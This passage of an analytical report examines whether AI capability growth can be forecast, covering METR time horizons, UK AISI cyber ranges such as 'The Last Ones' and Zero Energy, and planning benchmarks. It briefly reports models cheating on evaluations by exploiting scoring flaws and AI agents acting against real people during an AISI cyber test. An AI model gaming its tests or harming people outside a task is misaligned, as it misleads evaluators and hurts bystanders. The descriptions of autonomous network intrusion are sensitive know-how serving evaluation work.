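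Equal doublings of the horizon also don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had one of 60 minutes. Much of that increase was in the range where difficulty hardly rose, so the horizon may have grown faster than the underlying ability.

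### A half-life for AI agents

In 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple rule behind METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Success then declines exponentially with length:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50 percent horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If a task gets twice as long, the success rate is squared. The rule is a version of the 32-step arithmetic that doesn't need a list of steps. It would also explain why a model that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. With a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

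Reliability is often what a military user needs most, and the rule predicts how the time horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 80 percent horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about one seventh of it and the 99 percent horizon about one seventieth. Using METR's original doubling time of seven months, Ord calculates that AI would reach a given task length at 80 percent reliability about a year after reaching it at 50 percent, at 99 percent after about four years and at 99.9 percent after about six.

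METR's results show a larger gap between 50 percent and 80 percent horizons than Ord's rule predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, while the rule predicts three times. The gap was even larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its 50 percent horizon on METR's older set of tasks was 4 hours and 49 minutes, from which the rule predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon was very wide, but even its lower end, 110 minutes, would imply an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes. The 27-minute figure is also an uncertain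 estimate, so this result doesn't clearly refute the rule. But the rule overestimated the 80 percent horizon in both cases, so a planner who used it would have expected too much reliability on short tasks.

The constant-failure-rate rule gives conservative estimates of success on long tasks. For a task of about 19 hours, four times Opus 4.5's horizon, it gives a 6 percent chance of success, while a logistic curve through the two measured horizons gives 31 percent. The difference is large for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

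Ord has since changed his mind. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that failure rates systematically decline as a task goes on. Zhao argues that METR's curves can't support this conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 80 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,600 minutes on the other half. Its failure rate on each task would be constant, but its average success rate would fall to 80 percent at about 55 minutes and to 50 percent at about 260 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The failure rate would seem to decline only because the agent tends to fail the harder tasks sooner, so the tasks it hasn't yet failed are increasingly the easier ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

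Zhao uses how often repeated runs of the same task agree to estimate how the risk of failure changes within a task. In METR's data, the runs on a task all had the same outcome 83 percent of the time, against about 60 percent if they were independent, according to a count that Zhao cites. For five leading models on the older set of tasks, the results suggest that the risk doesn't decline and may rise, which would fit what Sinha and colleagues saw in their running totals. On the newer set, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that researchers can't check with METR's data, and Zhao acknowledges that human time may simply be a loose measure of difficulty. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

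### Three doubling times

METR reported in March 2025 that the leading models' 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the doubling time over three periods. The last two columns of the table extend each trend from the update's figure of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

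| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours |

After two years, the slowest trend gives a task of less than two working weeks, and the fastest gives one of 40 working weeks. Both trends come from the same table and extend a straight line on a logarithmic graph. A forecast therefore requires choosing a period as well as assuming smooth growth.

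The shorter periods give faster growth mainly because they leave out the slow early years. The choice of tasks also matters. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with METR's older task set and 131 days with the new one. The trend became steeper because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR believes the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The trends are also based on few models. In the update, METR re-estimated 14 models, 11 of which were the best available when they came out, and kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

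It is harder to say whether growth really sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the update, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. It argues that developers could increase this kind of training very quickly while it still cost little compared with the rest. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. He had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might produce a leap to eight-hour tasks by then, but progress sped up somewhat without any very large jump, even though several training runs were much bigger than GPT-4's.

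That is good evidence that growth at the frontier is smooth, but it still surprised forecasters. If the trend since 2019 had held, the leading model would have reached a 16-hour horizon around October 2026. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in March and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. Extrapolating from the trend since 2024 would have given about the right date.

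A narrower forecast, for models that must answer at once without writing out any reasoning, failed more plainly. Researchers had measured these models' time horizons, and their median forecast from data up to April 2026 was that the horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Astra therefore passed the 2028 figure more than a year early and may already have reached the 2030 figure. One model isn't enough to show whether the trend changed or the forecast was based on the wrong trend from the start.

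METR's curve also shows roughly how suddenly users would gain an ability. If $\beta$ is 1, the horizon has to grow 81-fold for success on tasks of a given length to rise from 10 to 90 percent. That takes just over six doublings, or about 27 months at 131 days each. A planner who tests models on many tasks of one length should therefore get a couple of years' notice. On a single task, such as breaking into one particular system, success can rise much faster, because models tend to solve a given task nearly always or hardly ever.

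### Where the measurements run out

By 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Its 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released a month before that test, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

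The human times are also less certain for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January update that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Results near the ceiling also depend more on how analysts process them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones.

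Cheating may be the worst of these problems. A model can sometimes pass an automatic test without doing the task, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's staff look for such runs and rescore them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, the estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of between four and five doublings. Changing the scoring rule, the issue that started the argument about emergence, can therefore move the newest point on the trend line by more than a year of progress, even at the fastest of the three rates.

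METR has since moved to harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

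Longer tasks aren't necessarily more realistic. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks differ from real work. A program can score all of the tasks. None involves other agents who might cooperate or compete, few require the model to use a scarce resource well, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. Military operations usually involve all three, along with an enemy who reacts. Witkin goes too far in saying that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about where AI is heading, since it did track a large and steady improvement. But a time horizon measured on tasks without these features is probably too long, by an unknown amount, for tasks carried out against an enemy.

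Time horizons also vary by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, math contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons in other fields also seemed to grow exponentially, but from different starting levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster can therefore assume a similar exponential trend in a field such as military planning, but not the same current horizon.

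Time horizons may be much shorter on AI companies' own work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 analysis, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their staff gave to models. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after the analysis adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes long at Google. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon on METR's tasks was about 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a problem, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. The analysis also finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Staff may have handed over harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

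## Did cyber skill arrive smoothly or in a jump?

Cyber skill improved steadily from 2023 to early 2026, and then two models released in April 2026 did much better than the trend. The best public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023. A forecaster who extended AISI's trend line would have correctly expected models to carry out longer attacks soon, but later than they actually did. The average number of steps that models completed in a simulated attack was a better warning sign than the number of attacks they finished.

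### Rising scores on short tasks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023, models completed less than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half. Models also became able to finish longer tasks. The length at which they succeeded on half their attempts grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025.

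Progress looks more sudden on expert-level tasks, which usually call for more than ten years' experience. No model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time. In March 2026, AISI described a similar rise in tests by Irregular, a security company, where success on hard tasks had gone from near zero to roughly 60 percent. But models had been getting better at easier tasks for two years by then, so anyone watching those had some warning.

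AISI measures the rate of progress with a suite of just under a hundred narrow tasks, in each of which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The institute then calculates an 80 percent time horizon, much as METR does for software. Models get at most 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what newer models can do. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12.

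### Two doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. The Trends Report calls this figure an upper bound, so AISI already thought the doubling time might be shorter. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

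AISI describes the change as an acceleration, though part of it may come from the choice of period. The graph in the Trends Report starts in 2023, while the February estimate starts with the first thinking models. METR's doubling time also shortens when the slow early years are excluded. The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results.

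Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends. In May, AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It also cautions that its fitted curve is not a prediction. Defense planners will want to extend such curves anyway, so it matters how well this would have worked in the past.

### A forecast checked after the event

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. With a doubling time of $d$ months, the forecast for $t$ months later is

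$$H(t) = 16 \times 2^{t/d} \text{ minutes}$$

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after Sonnet 4.5. The last column of the table shows how long each trend would take to reach a two-hour horizon.

| Doubling time | Forecast after six months | Time to reach two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 27 minutes | 23 months |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 39 minutes | 14 months |
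| 4.1 months (fastest with one model left out) | 44 minutes | 12 months |

Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, within the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. All three forecasts look far too low compared with tasks of eight hours or more.

That comparison exaggerates the error because a model can solve the longest tasks and still fail shorter ones. Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks, even with a budget of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, puts the 80 percent horizon of frontier models at roughly two hours under the usual cap. By that figure, the faster trend's prediction was too low by a factor of three. Models reached two hours about eight months earlier than the faster trend predicted and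 about 17 months earlier than the slower one predicted.

The starting point is also doubtful, because AISI later described Sonnet 4.5 as behind the cyber frontier of its day, so it probably lay below the fitted line. If the best model of the time had a horizon twice as long, the two main forecasts would rise to 54 and 78 minutes, and the faster trend would be only about three months late. AISI avoided this problem by comparing the new models with the fitted line itself, and still found them well above it. The trend did underestimate the models, but the error could be anything from a few months to more than a year.

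The suite's ceiling adds to the uncertainty, because six long tasks can't show how quickly a model's success would fall beyond 12 hours. AISI also reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, a problem METR has had with its software tasks too.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to have a lead of six to 18 months before another company released a model with similar cyber skills. GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks. Two companies are unlikely to get equally lucky with a training run in the same month, so the more plausible explanation is that both had improved their methods in ways the trend line didn't capture.

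### What the token cap hides

All the horizons in the table depend on the 2.5-million-token cap. When AISI raised it to 50 million, the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14, and that of one slightly weaker model rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. A planner could therefore get a sevenfold difference in measured skill from the same models and tasks by changing only the cap.

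The token cap affects long tasks most. AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A model that fails an eight-hour task may simply have run out of tokens. The cap therefore acts much like an all-or-nothing metric, because a model that would need three million tokens scores zero while a slightly more efficient one gets full marks. Mythos Preview solved the longest tasks with fewer tokens than AISI's rule of thumb would suggest, so some of its success on them may reflect efficiency.

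Raising the token cap makes recent progress look faster, so it doesn't remove the surprise. Over the past year of releases, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. Older models gained little from a higher cap because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, while newer ones keep improving as they use more tokens. A cap that barely limited models in 2024 limited them seriously by 2026, and a trend line fitted under a constant cap misses part of that change.

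A model's measured skill also depends on its harness, the instructions and tools around it. In the Trends Report, AISI describes spending two weeks improving the harness for one model, which raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The best setup also needed only about 13 percent of the tokens to match the score of an unimproved one. An attacker who did the same could get results that no one would have predicted from a standard test of the model.

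### Steps completed and attacks finished

Isolated tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also built cyber ranges. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. The models start with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

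AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview, ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, about 40 percent more, and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. The improvement looks more like a jump when measured by finished attacks than by average steps.

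The per-step arithmetic shows how the two scores fit together. If a model has the same chance $p$ of getting through each step, and a run stops at the first failure, then the average number of steps is

$$\text{average steps} = \sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p}$$

and the chance of finishing is $p^{32}$. The values of $p$ in the table are the ones that give the averages AISI observed.

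| Model | Average steps | Per-step rate | Expected finishes in ten runs | Actual finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 0.976 | 4.6 | 3 |

Under this formula, Mythos Preview needed only to halve the error rate per step, and Opus 4.6 should already have finished about a fifth of its runs. A forecaster who knew Opus 4.6's average in February would therefore have expected some model to finish the range very soon, while one who knew only the number of finished attacks would have seen zero for every model tested.

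Ten runs are too few to read much into either count. A model that finishes a fifth of its runs on average has about an 11 percent chance of finishing none out of ten. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good, the three successes would still all have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The first completion is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between the two models than the rise in average steps.

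AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development). It finished in 6 of 10 runs, and luck is no longer a good explanation for the gap between it and Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 in its first test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, while AISI gives 3 of 10 in its May update. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had the same name as the old one, so an analyst tracking releases could have missed the improvement.

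The token budget limits these results too. No model has finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, and AISI ran two of the oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only up to 10 million. They would very probably have failed with a larger budget, but we can infer little from their zeros about how far they were from success.

### Are some steps harder than others?

Both models finished less often than the constant-rate formula predicts, which is what we would expect if a few hard steps stopped most runs. But the shortfalls are small enough to be due to chance, and an average can't show where individual runs stopped.

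In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 may lack a skill that the next step needs, or it may lose track of what it is doing in a long attack. AISI says that the step counts alone can't distinguish the two. The difference matters to forecasters because a missing skill might arrive all at once, while a tendency to lose track would probably fade gradually.

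A second range gives clearer evidence that steps are not equally hard. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, and the newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs. If all steps within a range were equally hard, the newer checkpoint's success rate per step would be 0.84 on "Cooling Tower" and 0.98 on "The Last Ones". The error rate per step is ten times higher on the range with fewer steps, so a forecaster can't apply one network's per-step rate to another.

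Human working time is a better predictor here. On AISI's narrow tasks, frontier models with a budget of 50 million tokens had an 80 percent horizon of about 14 hours. Under Ord's rule of a constant failure rate, such a model should finish a 20-hour task about 73 percent of the time. The newer Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour range in 60 percent of its runs, which is well within the margin of error. This check is loose because the two tests used different budgets and 14 hours is already longer than any task in the suite. Still, it suggests that results on short cyber tasks can predict fairly well how models will do on a long attack, if they have enough tokens.

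### The range that was supposed to last

"The Last Ones" contains a route its builders planted for models to find. AISI spent five months on a tougher range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy test in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This is the sharpest change in AISI's record, and the people who built the test did not expect it.

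The step arithmetic doesn't easily explain a change this large. Eleven successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 percent. Suppose Sol's true rate was 5 percent and the attack took 32 equal steps. Astra would then have needed to cut the error rate per step about ninefold to reach even 72 percent, compared with the twofold cut between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It seems more likely that Zero Energy has a few hard obstacles that Astra could get past and Sol couldn't. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. But those ranges had planted routes, so models had less reason to do these things there.

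The result is less surprising if Sol came close to succeeding, because a model that gets stuck at the last obstacle scores the same zero as one that never gets started. Other measures changed less abruptly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a sharp increase in overall cyber capability, but on evasion, one of the skills it tests, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51. Run times and costs also keep changing after the success rate reaches 100 percent. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

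The conditions favored the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, and the range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

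Independent tests earlier in the year gave a more cautious picture. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of realistic ranges published in June, found that leading systems completed a fair number of attack tasks, but their results varied widely from run to run and they struggled with long sequences of steps inside a network. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy is consistent with this, since the ranges and the models differ, but it suggests that the June verdict of "far from reliable" was a poor guide to what models could do by the end of the year.

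The timing of AISI's tests also makes progress look more abrupt than it was. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its highest-risk evaluations and, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains, was able to resume most of its work around the start of October. GPT-6 Astra had come out in September, so the ability to solve Zero Energy existed for some time before the December announcement. A graph should date that ability from the model's release.

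### How soon others catch up

Forecasting when a rival will catch up may be easier than forecasting the next advance at the frontier. AISI found that in mid-2026 the best open-weight (downloadable) models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open models would also repeat the large gains of April.

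The first evidence came from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment a week later. K3 trailed the leading American closed models, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, concludes that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is "no longer confined to a small set of closed models". Moonshot announced K3 less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, slightly sooner than AISI's range implied.

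Haigh uses a lag of four to six months to predict that open models will match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. This forecast doesn't depend on whether the frontier moves smoothly or in jumps, because it assumes only that followers will take about as long to catch up as before. It could fail if a developer relies on a method others can't copy or computing power they can't buy. It also doesn't cover a state that keeps its best model secret.

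### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's risk levels can make continuous growth in skill look like a jump. The company first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026, in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the next level up. Constantin reports that AISI's results on Zero Energy support that rating for both Astra models.

The two ratings are seven months apart. At AISI's February rate of growth, the cyber time horizon would almost triple in that time, without anything unusual happening on either date. A rating changes when the skill crosses a threshold the company set in advance. The date also depends on how cautious the company is. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" as a precaution, and a less cautious company could have rated the same model lower.

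The lines are open to interpretation. AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra broke into it every time. Irregular tested the same model and found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" can describe anything from a well-run company's network to a military command system.

A planner who counts levels will also miss progress within a level. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating, although the newer model did the same job in about a third of the time and for less than half the cost.

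## Can planning skill be forecast from its trend?

Forecasters can extend a trend in planning skill only where plans can be checked reliably. On tasks where a program can check whether a plan works, models have gone from almost complete failure to matching specialized software in a few years. Forecasters could not have told from the trend when that rise would start, but extending the trend worked fairly well once the rise had begun. There is hardly any trend to extend when experts have to judge the plan, as with a military course of action.

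Routing forty fuel trucks between depots has fixed rules, and a program can confirm that every truck arrives. But there is no agreed way to grade a choice between holding a river line and counterattacking. Competent staffs may disagree, and winning the battle wouldn't prove that the choice was right.

### Plans that a program can check

Common-sense tasks make it hard to tell whether a model is planning or repeating something it has read. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) therefore uses the kinds of problems that researchers set in planning competitions. In Blocksworld, for example, the model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and a program checks whether the plan reaches the goal. Disguised versions replace the names of the objects and actions but keep the logic.

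Early models planned poorly. GPT-4 solved 34 percent of the Blocksworld problems, according to *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a study of military planning. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati called progress since GPT-3 "surprisingly slow" in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). They also tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found a huge improvement, though its scores were still far from perfect. A later paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), adds that o1 was expensive to run. Extending the slow trend would not have predicted o1's improvement, because it came from a new way of training.

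PlanBench can no longer show much improvement. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 percent on four PlanBench datasets, two of them disguised. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces a harder test of 360 new tasks in eight domains. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench, and can take more than 1,000 steps. The last row of the table shows a conventional planning program that won an international competition in 2023.

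| System | Ordinary tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

OpenAI's models scored 0, 0 and 152 on the disguised tasks. Most of this apparently emergent jump probably reflects the change in training that began with o1, since GPT-5 is a thinking model and GPT-4.1 isn't. DeepSeek's R1, also a thinking model, was first released in January 2025, three months before GPT-4.1, and solved 157 ordinary tasks to GPT-4.1's 20. The table has no OpenAI thinking model before GPT-5, which makes the rise look more sudden than it was. Google's three models were all thinking models, and their scores rose without a comparable jump.

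Totals can also hide weak spots. In Rovers, a domain about managing vehicles and resources, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the best planning program solved 34. Such programs usually need only seconds on a single processor core, so a military staff could use one alongside a model, and a forecast based on the model alone may underestimate what they could do together. *End-to-end PDDL Planning* describes a system in which models work in the formal language that planning programs use. With this system, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four PlanBench datasets, far more than it solved on its own.

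### A collapse instead of a jump

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study from Apple, reported that thinking models solved small puzzles but that their accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size, something like emergence in reverse. Critics again attributed the result to the test.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes

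$$M = 2^N - 1 \text{ moves}$$

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models ran out of room to write their answers, and estimates 10 tokens per move. With a limit of 65,536 tokens, the same as for Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, a model could write out a solution for 12 disks, which needs about 41,000 tokens, but not for 13, which needs about 82,000. If the model had to repeat the full list of moves at every step, a solution with $M$ moves would need about $5M^2$ tokens, and the model would run out at 7 disks. Either way, its score would drop to zero from one puzzle size to the next, even if its method was correct.

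Even a low error rate per move can cause a steep drop in the share of Tower of Hanoi puzzles solved, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would solve about 60 percent of puzzles with 9 disks and 13 percent of those with 11.

A second puzzle, River Crossing, had a worse flaw. Pairs of people must cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, so the study had marked models wrong for failing impossible problems. Apple's researchers reply that most models already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is a good reply, because the three-pair puzzle has a solution that takes only about 110 tokens to write out.

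The researchers also gave the models an explicit algorithm for solving the puzzles, but it didn't help. They see this as evidence of a deeper failure to carry out logical steps. On long puzzles, however, a model that runs out of space for its answer, or makes one mistake in a thousand moves, would fail even if it knew the method.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance still declines rapidly as River Crossing puzzles get bigger. Yet in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. The point of collapse depends on the model, the puzzle and how long the answer can be, so it is no better evidence of a permanent ceiling than the flat curves of 2022 were.

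### Working out the rules first

The models in these tests know all the rules in advance, which military planners rarely do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, withholds them. It consists of 135 simple games on a grid of colored cells, 110 of them private. The player gets no instructions and no stated goal, and has to discover both by acting. Each game has several levels, and the score for a level is

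$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model takes and $h$ is the number taken by a typical human who finished the level. (The paper's text puts the maximum at 115 percent, though this formula gives 132.) A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent. At five times as many, which earns 4 percent, the test stops the model. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes three levels out of five can earn at most 40 percent of the game's credit.

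The table shows scores on one private set, with the foundation's standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The best score at the March release was first reported as 0.37 percent, and the foundation revised it to 0.50 percent in April. The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Sol's from The Decoder, and the last two from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

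The squared formula explains little of this rise. A model that finished every level, however wastefully, would score at least 4 percent, so the models of spring 2026 were failing to finish most levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally needs about as many actions as people do, so squaring barely lowers its score. The extra weight on later levels matters more. A model that went from finishing three levels out of five to finishing all five would rise from 40 to 100 percent, though the share of levels it finished would rise only from 60 to 100 percent.

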